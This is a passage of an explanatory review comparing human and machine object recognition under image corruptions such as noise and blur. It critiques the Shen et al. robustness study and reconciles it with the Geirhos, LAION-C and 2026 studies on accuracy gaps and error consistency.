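Uniform and Gaussian noise both add a random amount to each pixel. With uniform noise, all amounts within a fixed range are equally likely, so there is a limit to how much any pixel can change. Gaussian noise follows a bell curve and occasionally changes a pixel much more. People performed about equally well with both, but most of the networks had higher HMRI and MRSI values under uniform noise.

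The difference came from heavily damaged images. Up to a visual change of 0.8, Shen and colleagues found no significant difference between the networks' curves for the two types of noise. Above 0.8, the most robust networks, such as DINOv2-giant and Tian_DeiT-S, could still recognise objects that people could not, and did so better under uniform noise.

This difference probably comes from the networks, since people found the two noises about equally hard at the same visual change. Without the human answers, it could also have come from VIF, which takes account of the variance of the noise but not the shape of its distribution. VIF might therefore rate two images as equally damaged when one is harder to recognise.

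The human data are a less exact check above 0.8, where accuracy falls steeply. If human accuracy drops from 95% to 5% in that range, moving the curve sideways by 0.01 changes the area under it by about 0.009. By comparison, the MRSI values for accuracy in the paper's retraining results are all 0.025 or lower. A difference between the human curves too small for the experiment to detect could therefore account for part of the difference in MRSI.

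An engineer often won't know which distribution a camera's noise follows. In that case it is safest to test the network on several kinds of noise and use the lowest score.

### Blur and the other corruptions

Across all 14 corruptions, Shen and colleagues found the largest remaining gaps under blur. Their retraining experiment, described below, includes scores for two ordinary networks under three of the corruptions. Multiplying 1 − HMRI by the human area converts each score into people's average lead:

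| People's average lead in accuracy (points) | Median blur | Glass blur | Frost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 31 | 35 | 39 |
| SIN | 32 | 49 | 40 |

For the standard ResNet-50, frost leaves a larger gap than either type of blur, so the finding about blur is a general pattern that doesn't hold for every network.

People may do well on blur partly because they see so much of it. Anything outside the eye's focus is blurred, whereas most ImageNet photographs are fairly sharp. *Exploring the robust nature of human visual object recognition* tested this idea with convolutional networks. Networks trained repeatedly on blurry objects became more robust to blur and matched human behaviour and brain activity better on both blurry and clear images. Training that moved from blurry to clear images, as a baby's vision does, helped with faces but not objects. The thesis suggests that continuing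 to see blur in adulthood may help people recognise objects.

The scale may also account for part of the gap. People do well across nearly the whole range for defocus blur, so a network that starts to fail halfway through it scores much lower than they do.

Xu and colleagues graded difficulty by human accuracy rather than VIF, so their results provide some evidence that the gap isn't only a product of VIF. They used low-pass filtering, which removes fine detail much as blur does. Models were usually more accurate than people on the easiest images, but people often did better at the strongest filtering levels where they still answered above chance. The size of that human lead is uncertain because each condition had only four participants.

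### Did vision transformers do best?

Shen and colleagues call vision transformers the most promising architecture for reaching human-level robustness. They report that the three they tested did best under Gaussian noise, uniform noise and the other corruptions. This doesn't quite fit their ranking for Gaussian noise, where the top three include a convolutional network, Singh_ConvNeXt-L-ConvStem, but not Tian_DeiT-S, one of the three vision transformers. CLIP and Liu_Swin-L are also built on transformers, but they are grouped separately in the study, and neither is in the top three for Gaussian noise.

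Training could explain much of the transformers' success. DINOv2-giant was trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and the two DeiT networks came out of research on robustness to common corruptions. Separating the effects of architecture and training would require a transformer and a convolutional network of similar size, trained on the same images with the same methods.

### Retraining on the tested damage

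Shen and colleagues also tried to make two of the weaker networks, the standard ResNet-50 and SIN, more robust. They corrupted about 12,000 photographs, around 1% of the ImageNet training set, over the continuous range, then fine-tuned all the weights of both networks on these images. The number of passes through the images depended on the network, but about five were usually enough to show progress.

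Every score improved:

| Network | Corruption | Average accuracy | HMRI for accuracy | HMRI for consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | Median blur | 0.532 → 0.694 | 0.635 → 0.828 | 0.673 → 0.854 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Frost | 0.429 → 0.575 | 0.521 → 0.690 | 0.572 → 0.804 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | Glass blur | 0.468 → 0.647 | 0.569 → 0.770 | 0.603 → 0.866 |
| SIN | Median blur | 0.522 → 0.650 | 0.624 → 0.774 | 0.710 → 0.852 |
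| SIN | Frost | 0.423 → 0.517 | 0.512 → 0.625 | 0.618 → 0.768 |
| SIN | Glass blur | 0.334 → 0.572 | 0.407 → 0.687 | 0.478 → 0.809 |

After retraining, people's average lead in accuracy over the standard ResNet-50 under glass blur fell from about 35 points to 19. Across the six cases, retraining closed between 23% and 53% of the gap in HMRI for accuracy. These gains are large for so little training and suggest that a good part of the gap comes from what the networks saw in training rather than from a fixed limit of their design.

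It isn't clear how much the continuous range contributed, because Shen and colleagues don't compare the retrained networks with one fine-tuned on the five preset levels, which could have improved just as much. The standard ResNet-50 had trained on ordinary photographs and SIN on repainted ones, so almost any training on glass blur might have helped them. They are therefore poor support for the paper's claim that retraining helps even networks already optimised for ImageNet-C's corruptions.

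The text also says that the experiment uses motion blur, frost and glass blur because ImageNet-C covers little of their range, but the results replace motion blur with median blur, which isn't an ImageNet-C corruption.

The biggest open question is whether the gains carry over to other types of corruption. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained directly on one type of distortion consistently beat people on that type but generalised extremely poorly to others. The retrained ResNet-50 could have the same problem, and its published scores cover only corruptions it was trained on.

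The paper also doesn't give accuracy on clean images after retraining. A network's HMRI could rise even if it got worse at sharp photographs, as long as it improved more on blurred ones. On frost and glass blur, consistency rose by 4 to 6 points more than accuracy. This could mean the retrained networks now make more of the same mistakes before and after an image is corrupted, but checking this would require the clean accuracy.

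A more informative experiment would fine-tune three copies of a network for the same length of time, one on clean photographs, one on images corrupted at ImageNet-C's preset levels and one on images corrupted across the continuous range. Testing all three on clean images, on the corruption used in fine-tuning and on a new corruption would show what the continuous images add.

### Is the gap larger than previously known?

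Shen and colleagues conclude that the gap between people and networks is "larger than previously known", and they repeat this in their 2025 conference version. They compare their results with benchmarks that use preset corruption strengths, such as ImageNet-C, and with the 2021 study by Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, but neither comparison establishes the claim.

ImageNet-C has no human answers, so it provides no earlier measurement of the gap between people and networks. Tests on ImageNet-C show that leaving out parts of the corruption range can change how networks rank against each other, but they don't compare networks with people. Shen and colleagues could estimate how the range affects the gap by measuring it in their own data, first at only the corruption levels ImageNet-C covers and then over the full range, but they don't report this calculation.

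Wider coverage can also make the gap smaller. In the invented example from the section on scores, people's accuracy stays at 95% up to a visual change of 0.8, then falls steadily to 5% at 1, while the model's accuracy is 0.95 − 0.6*v*. On the upper half of the scale, where nearly all of ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise images are, people average 77% and the model 50%, a gap of 27 points. Over the full range the gap is 21 points, because the model is closer to human accuracy on the milder half.

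For blur, the claim is more plausible. ImageNet-C's defocus blur stops at a visual change of about 0.8, but people can still recognise many objects beyond that. The blurrier images it leaves out may include many that people get right and networks get wrong, and adding them would widen the gap.

The comparison with the 2021 study has a different problem, because several things changed at once:

- **Corruptions:** Six of the 14 corruptions in the new study are kinds of blur, where networks do worst. The 2021 data include low-pass filtering, but also high-pass filtering, changes in contrast and several other distortions. A different mix can change the average gap even if the networks and people perform exactly as before.
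- **Networks:** The two studies tested different sets of networks. To isolate the effect of coverage, one would have to run the same networks on both sets of images.
- **Scoring:** The two studies appear to have used different rules for translating a network's 1,000 classes into the 16 categories.
- **People and viewing conditions:** Moving from a laboratory to online testing would probably lower the human scores and shrink the gap, so it is unlikely to explain a larger one.

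Improvement after retraining shows only that a network had room to improve. Shen and colleagues also treat it as evidence that benchmarks with preset corruption strengths can't detect the full gap. But ImageNet-C, which uses preset strengths, might have revealed the same weakness, since a standard ResNet-50 does badly on it too.

The results are good evidence that in 2024 these networks were less robust than people, especially under blur. It is still unclear whether the gap was larger than earlier tests had found.

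### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated the human comparison or tested 2025 or 2026 models on the visual-change scale. More recent studies used other scales. Dünkel and colleagues graded their images by a generator setting, and Xu and colleagues reused the 2021 human data. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that the best models matched or beat people on the study's artificial distortions, so the 2024 ranking of people above all networks may well be out of date.

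Testing a newer model would take little work and no new participants, because Shen and colleagues have released their images, human answers and code. At the speed they report, testing one network on all 14 corruptions would take about 7 to 14 hours, though a very large model would take longer. For a vision-language model, the tester would also have to write a prompt that makes it choose one of the 16 categories, and check that the wording doesn't change the score much.

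## Why other studies find people ahead, level or behind

Since 2018, studies comparing people with image classifiers have found people ahead, then level with the best models, then behind them. Shen and colleagues found that people still lead under blur, which doesn't fit neatly into that sequence. Most of the conflict seems to come from the studies using different models and different kinds of image damage. Differences in how the studies tested people can't explain it, because they should have had the opposite effect on the results.

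### 2018: people ahead on nearly everything

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues compared people with three well-known networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, all trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs. How far people led depended on the damage:

| People's lead | Kinds of damage |
|---|---|
| Little or none | Greyscale, colours replaced by their opposites |
| Small | Low contrast, phase noise, power equalisation (which gives all images the same balance of coarse and fine patterns) |
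| Larger | Uniform noise, low-pass filtering (a blur), high-pass filtering (which keeps fine detail), rotation, three "eidolon" distortions that jumble local detail |

Networks trained on a single distortion beat people on it but usually failed on others. Two other networks were trained more broadly, one on every distortion in the set except uniform noise and the other on every one except salt-and-pepper noise. Both learned to handle all eight distortions they had seen, but they scored only 11% to 14% on the noise left out of their training. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

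So in 2018 people were ahead on distortions that the classifiers had not been trained on. Training on a distortion known in advance could put a classifier ahead of people on that distortion, but not on new ones.

### 2021: a partly closed gap

Three years later, Geirhos and colleagues tested 52 models on 17 sets of altered images. Twelve sets reused the 2018 degradations, but the team collected new human answers because each person in 2018 had seen different pictures. The other five sets were sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, pictures repainted in an artistic style, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another.

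The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 sets, including uniform noise, where people had led by a wide margin in 2018. People kept their lead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, the shape-texture conflicts and low-pass filtering. The low-pass result agrees with Shen and colleagues, who found that people lead under blur.

The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Standard ImageNet training uses about a million images, but BiT-M trained on 14 million, Noisy Student on 300 million and SWSL on 940 million. Noisy Student outperformed people by a large margin on average over all 17 sets, although its design was fairly conventional. A vision transformer trained on 14 million images also outperformed people.

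Stronger adversarial training made networks more prone to errors on randomly corrupted images. Rotating an image by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

### LAION-C: the best models level or ahead

For LAION-C, in 2025, Li and colleagues made up distortions that hardly ever occur in photographs:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another photograph of similar colour.
- **Vertical Lines** redraws the picture as short, bent line segments.
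- **Glitched** shifts parts of the picture sideways and pulls the colour channels apart.
- **Luminance Checkerboard** lightens and darkens alternate squares.
- **Geometric Shapes** covers the picture with 150 to 1,000 circles, stars and other figures.
- **Stickers** covers it with 100 to 1,200 small patches from other photographs.

Each distortion has five levels, and the top level is where either people or ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, fell to chance. Applying every distortion at every level to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories gives about 131,000 images.

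Nineteen students each completed 600 trials in a dark laboratory, 11,400 in all. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on a category. High scores could earn them a small bonus. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on the full set, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 48,000 of the images.

| Accuracy (%) | Average person | Best person | Best vision model listed | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
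|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 34.9 |
| Vertical Lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 37.0 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 46.2 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 |
| Geometric Shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 |

The best models scored about the same as the best person on the first three distortions and 18 to 41 points higher on the other three. People still scored higher than every model at the strongest level of Vertical Lines.

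The 67.5% in the bottom row is the score of one model, EVA-G, a very large vision transformer. The 55.2% is probably an average of different people's best scores, because each participant seems to have seen only two distortions, with about 300 pictures of each. With about six people per distortion, the top scorer among equally able people would score about 3.6 points above their true ability through luck alone. The models still scored higher, even though this luck slightly inflates the human figure.

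It is less clear whether the models were better at recognising objects. The stickers hide an average of 66% of the object at the lowest level and 92% at the highest, and Li and colleagues suspect that the best models use whatever background remains visible. If stickers hide most of a boat, the water around it is a good clue, but a model that relies on water will do badly with a boat on a trailer.

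They also suggest that some models learned to handle hidden objects because they were trained partly by filling in missing parts of pictures. This can't be the whole explanation, because BEiT-v2-L was also trained this way and did fairly well on stickers (43.8%) but poorly on shapes (11.8%).

The published figures for stickers and shapes also conflict. In the main results, the vision transformer ViT-H scores 64.4% on shapes and 24.6% on stickers. In a separate breakdown by level, it averages about 12% on shapes and 45% on stickers. The checkerboard result doesn't have this problem and is the most convincing evidence of a large machine lead.

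### Are blur and noise still unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues avoided blur and noise because they think modern models have already been trained on many examples of both. For networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, a blurred picture was out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Many newer models are trained on huge collections of web images, which include out-of-focus snapshots, grainy night scenes and badly compressed files. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on similar corruptions rather than an ability to handle new ones.

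The LAION-C paper gives three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is closer to web training images than LAION-C is. First, a search of LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned web images, easily found pictures that resemble ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Second, models that all did well on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C got widely varying scores on LAION-C. Third, when a network was used to describe each collection numerically, the distance from LAION was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for LAION-C.

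The search shows that the training data contains blurred pictures, but not how many or how much the models learned from them. The second argument is weaker, since a test can be hard simply because it hides most of the object. The 2018 training experiments are better evidence that exposure matters, because the researchers controlled what each network was trained on. A similar experiment for web-trained models would train one model on a large collection of pictures and another on the same collection without the blurred ones, then compare the two on blur.

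Limited exposure to blurred images could explain part of the gap that Shen and colleagues found. Most of their networks had trained on ImageNet alone, and the two they retrained improved after a little training on blurred photographs. But even their best networks stayed behind people on blur, although DINOv2-giant and CLIP had trained on far larger collections, so having some blurred pictures in the training data evidently isn't always enough to match people.

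How much a model's familiarity with a distortion matters depends on the purpose of the test. An engineer whose camera produces blurred pictures wants a model that handles blur, whether or not it learned to do so from the web. A researcher who wants to know how a model will cope with unanticipated damage needs to test it on distortions it hasn't seen.

### Reconciling the results

The four main studies differ in almost every part of the design:

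| | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 | Shen and colleagues, 2024 | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Laboratory | Laboratory | Online | Laboratory |
| Human score used | Average | Average | Average | Mainly the best person |
| Viewing time | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Models | 3 | 52 | About 20 | 60 |
| Damage | 12 kinds | 17 kinds | 14 kinds, mostly noise and blur | 6 artificial kinds |
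| Who led | People, on nearly all | Best models, on 12 of 17 | People, except on very heavy noise | Best models, on 3 of 6, with 3 about level |

Viewing time, the most obvious explanation for the disagreement, should have had the opposite effect. People should do better with 2.5 seconds than with 0.2, yet the models beat them in the study that allowed more time. With a shorter view, the models' lead on LAION-C would probably have been even larger.

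EVA-G leads both the best person, by 12 points, and the average person, by more than 20, even though laboratory conditions and bonuses should have helped the participants. When scores are closer, the result depends on which person the model is compared with. GPT-4o is 7 points ahead of the average person and 1 point behind the best.

So the explanation must lie in the models, the damage or the scoring. The models clearly matter, because a ResNet-50 scored 19.9% on LAION-C, and a study that tested only networks of that kind would have reported a human lead of 27 points on the same pictures. But Shen and colleagues included newer networks such as DINOv2-giant, so old networks can't be the whole explanation.

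The kind of distortion probably explains much of the remaining difference between the two teams' results. If they had swapped image sets, they might have nearly swapped conclusions. People did better than models on blur in 2018, 2021 and 2024, and LAION-C doesn't include blur. It does include two distortions that hide the object and leave some background, which favors models that are good at using background.

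The comparison also depends on whose failures researchers use to choose the images. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) discusses an experiment in which researchers cropped or shrank photographs step by step until most people could no longer recognise the object. At the last step, the share of correct answers fell by 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machines, and the original researchers concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked. When a later study used a network's failures to choose the crops, accuracy dropped by a fairly large amount for the network and a small amount for people. The two selection procedures also differed in other ways, so the choice of whose failures to use may not explain all of the difference. The results are still a good reason to be careful with LAION-C, where a model's failures helped to set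 some of the levels.

Two studies can measure the same accuracies and still seem to conflict because they score them differently. Suppose a network is 1 point behind people over the first 80% of the visual-change scale and 20 points ahead over the rest. Its average accuracy is 3.2 points higher than people's, but if people's average is 0.86, its HMRI is about 0.99, because HMRI reaches 1 only when a model is never behind. One paper could correctly report that the network beats people, and another that it fails to match them over the whole range. This may help explain the different results for uniform noise in 2021 and 2024, but the gaps under blur are too large to be explained this way.

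Running the models that did best on LAION-C on the blurred images that Shen and colleagues released would directly test why the studies disagree. If EVA-G still trails people, the studies disagree mainly because they used different types of damage. If it doesn't, the 2024 result was mostly due to the models available at the time.

### The newest comparisons

Researchers have started to compare people with 2026 models, but mostly on puzzles about shape. Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou (2026), in *Semantic Apertures*, made pictures that look like a fogged bathroom mirror in which someone has wiped a clear patch in the shape of, say, a guitar. An unrelated scene shows through the patch, so the colours and textures give no help. Participants chose from ten options, and the two multimodal models got the same pictures and options:

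| | Accuracy on 498 pictures (%) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79.3 |
| People | 69.9 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 51.6 |

Seven ordinary image networks scored between 3.8% and 30.2% on nearly the same set, where guessing gives 10%. On these pictures, people are 9 points behind one current model, 18 points ahead of another and far ahead of the older kind of network. A general comparison between people and machines is too coarse to describe these results, because the outcome depends on the model.

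The human figure comes from 2,550 answers, about five per picture, and Vadaei and colleagues couldn't verify that the 51 completed forms came from 51 different people. They also tested only one strength of fog, so the study doesn't show how accuracy changes as fog thickens. A side experiment suggests that the fog, or the low contrast it causes, accounts for most of the image networks' loss of accuracy. DINOv2 recognised 54.2% of plain shapes placed in a mirror when choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet categories. Its accuracy fell to 15.0% with fog over a plain grey background, and to 6.5% with a photograph behind the fog.

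People did much better than models on *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether a viewer can combine local cues into a whole, though only seven people took part. On the same 60 questions, people averaged 66.7%, while three vision-language models each scored 30% or less. The best model beat people on one family of puzzles, 88% to 71%, but did far worse on another, scoring 18% against their 89%.

The participants in *GestaltBench* had to name what they saw, whereas those looking at the fogged mirrors chose from a list. The answer format can also affect a model's accuracy. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), GPT-4o classified images more accurately when it got a list of options than when it had to name the object freely, but Qwen3-VL did better without the list. Changing the format could therefore change how the same model compares with people.

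The two 2026 tests show that some current models can beat people on hard pictures. Neither test covers ordinary blur or noise over a range of strengths, so they don't settle whether people still lead on blur.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two observers can both get 80% right and fail on completely different pictures. A person checking a machine's answers will catch many of its errors if their mistakes are unrelated, but few if both fail on the same pictures.

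Error consistency measures this overlap. First count how often the two observers agree, in the sense that both are right or both are wrong. Then subtract the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If one observer's accuracy is *a* and the other's is *b*, the agreement expected by chance is *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A score of 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means that their failures overlap no more than expected by chance.

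The correction for chance matters on easy pictures. Two observers who are each 95% accurate will agree on at least 90% of pictures, even if they never get the same picture wrong. The agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so with no shared errors their error consistency is slightly negative, about −0.05.

Li and colleagues report that error consistency between people and models on LAION-C ranged from 0 to 0.4, though one of their figure captions gives 0.15 to 0.45. For two observers at 55% accuracy, a score of 0.4 means they are both right or both wrong on about 70% of pictures, compared with 50.5% by chance. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models succeed by using different strategies from people.

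That may be right, but low scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem. Only one person saw each LAION-C image, so nobody knows how consistent two people would have been. Large differences in accuracy also limit the score, so a model that is much more accurate than people will score low whatever strategy it uses. On the checkerboard images, the best model was 98.6% accurate and the average person 53.1%. At those accuracies, error consistency can't exceed about 0.03, even if people also missed every picture that the model missed.

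The same limit may have contributed to a pattern that Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021. More accurate models made mistakes more like people's on the five image sets where people were ahead, but not on the 12 where models were ahead. The highest possible score rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people, then falls once the model is more accurate than they are.

In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues found that most models made much the same mistakes, even when their designs and training methods were very different. They suspect that shared training data is responsible, and report that two identical networks trained on different images agree less than two different networks trained on the same images. Combining several ImageNet networks may therefore reduce errors less than an engineer would hope. CLIP and SWSL, which were trained on far more data, were partial exceptions and made more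 human-like mistakes on sketches.

Xu and colleagues, who graded the 2021 images by human accuracy, argue that comparisons of mistakes should hold difficulty constant. They compared mistakes within groups of similarly difficult conditions and counted how often two observers gave the same wrong label.

At moderate difficulty, the mistakes of convolutional networks were more human-like than those of vision transformers. At high difficulty, the order reversed. Models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP and BLIP, did well at both levels. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as two people agreed with each other.

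#### Which way the confusion runs

A model may mistake cats for dogs more often than dogs for cats. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) looked for such uneven errors in the human and network answers from 2018. For every pair of categories, they took the share of the first that an observer mistook for the second and subtracted the share of the second mistaken for the first. If someone calls 10% of cats dogs and 2% of dogs cats, the difference is 0.08.

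| | People | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Share of category pairs with a difference | 0.712 | 0.535 |
| Average size of the difference in those pairs | 0.042 | 0.141 |

People had small biases between many pairs of categories, while networks had fewer but much larger ones. Training on damaged images shrank the networks' biases to between 0.025 and 0.030, slightly below the human level, but didn't spread them over as many pairs. Fifteen modern models, including several that rank among the most human-like on error consistency, also differed from people.

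The size of the difference is probably a more reliable measure than the share of pairs. Any difference above zero counts towards the share, however small, so the share depends on the number of answers and errors. When Caglar and colleagues pooled the answers over levels of damage for their analysis of modern models, the human figure was 0.923.

#### Agreement when there is no right answer

Another approach is to use pictures with no correct label. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, generated pictures along a continuous scale from duck to rabbit. People switched from "duck" to "rabbit" near the middle. Eight ImageNet classifiers tended to switch earlier, so they labelled as rabbits some pictures that people still saw as ducks. Most of the classifiers also switched more sharply than people did.

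In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used four adversarially trained networks, apparently including the Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L networks that Shen and colleagues had tested. For each pair of networks, an image generator adjusted a picture until the two networks gave it different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. There were 1,008 pictures, and ten people judged each one.

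| Who predicts a person's choice | Agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| The four networks, on pictures designed to split them | 48.6 to 51.3 |
| 17 other adversarially trained networks | 60.7 to 73.2 |
| The majority of participants | 85.9 to 88.1 |

Guessing would give 50%. Because the search looked for disagreement, poor results from some networks are unsurprising, but the design didn't force all four down to chance. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, its predictions matched the simulated choices 85.5% to 87.9% of the time.

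The result for the other 17 networks is more informative, because nobody designed the pictures to fool them. On average they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed 81.3% of the time. But generated pictures on the border between a lion and a race car are very different from the view through a frosted windscreen, so these figures don't predict how often the networks would disagree with a driver.

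Reznik and colleagues also checked whether better networks agreed with people more. They found no reliable link between agreement and network size, accuracy on clean images or accuracy under attack, but with a sample of 17 they could easily have missed a moderate link.
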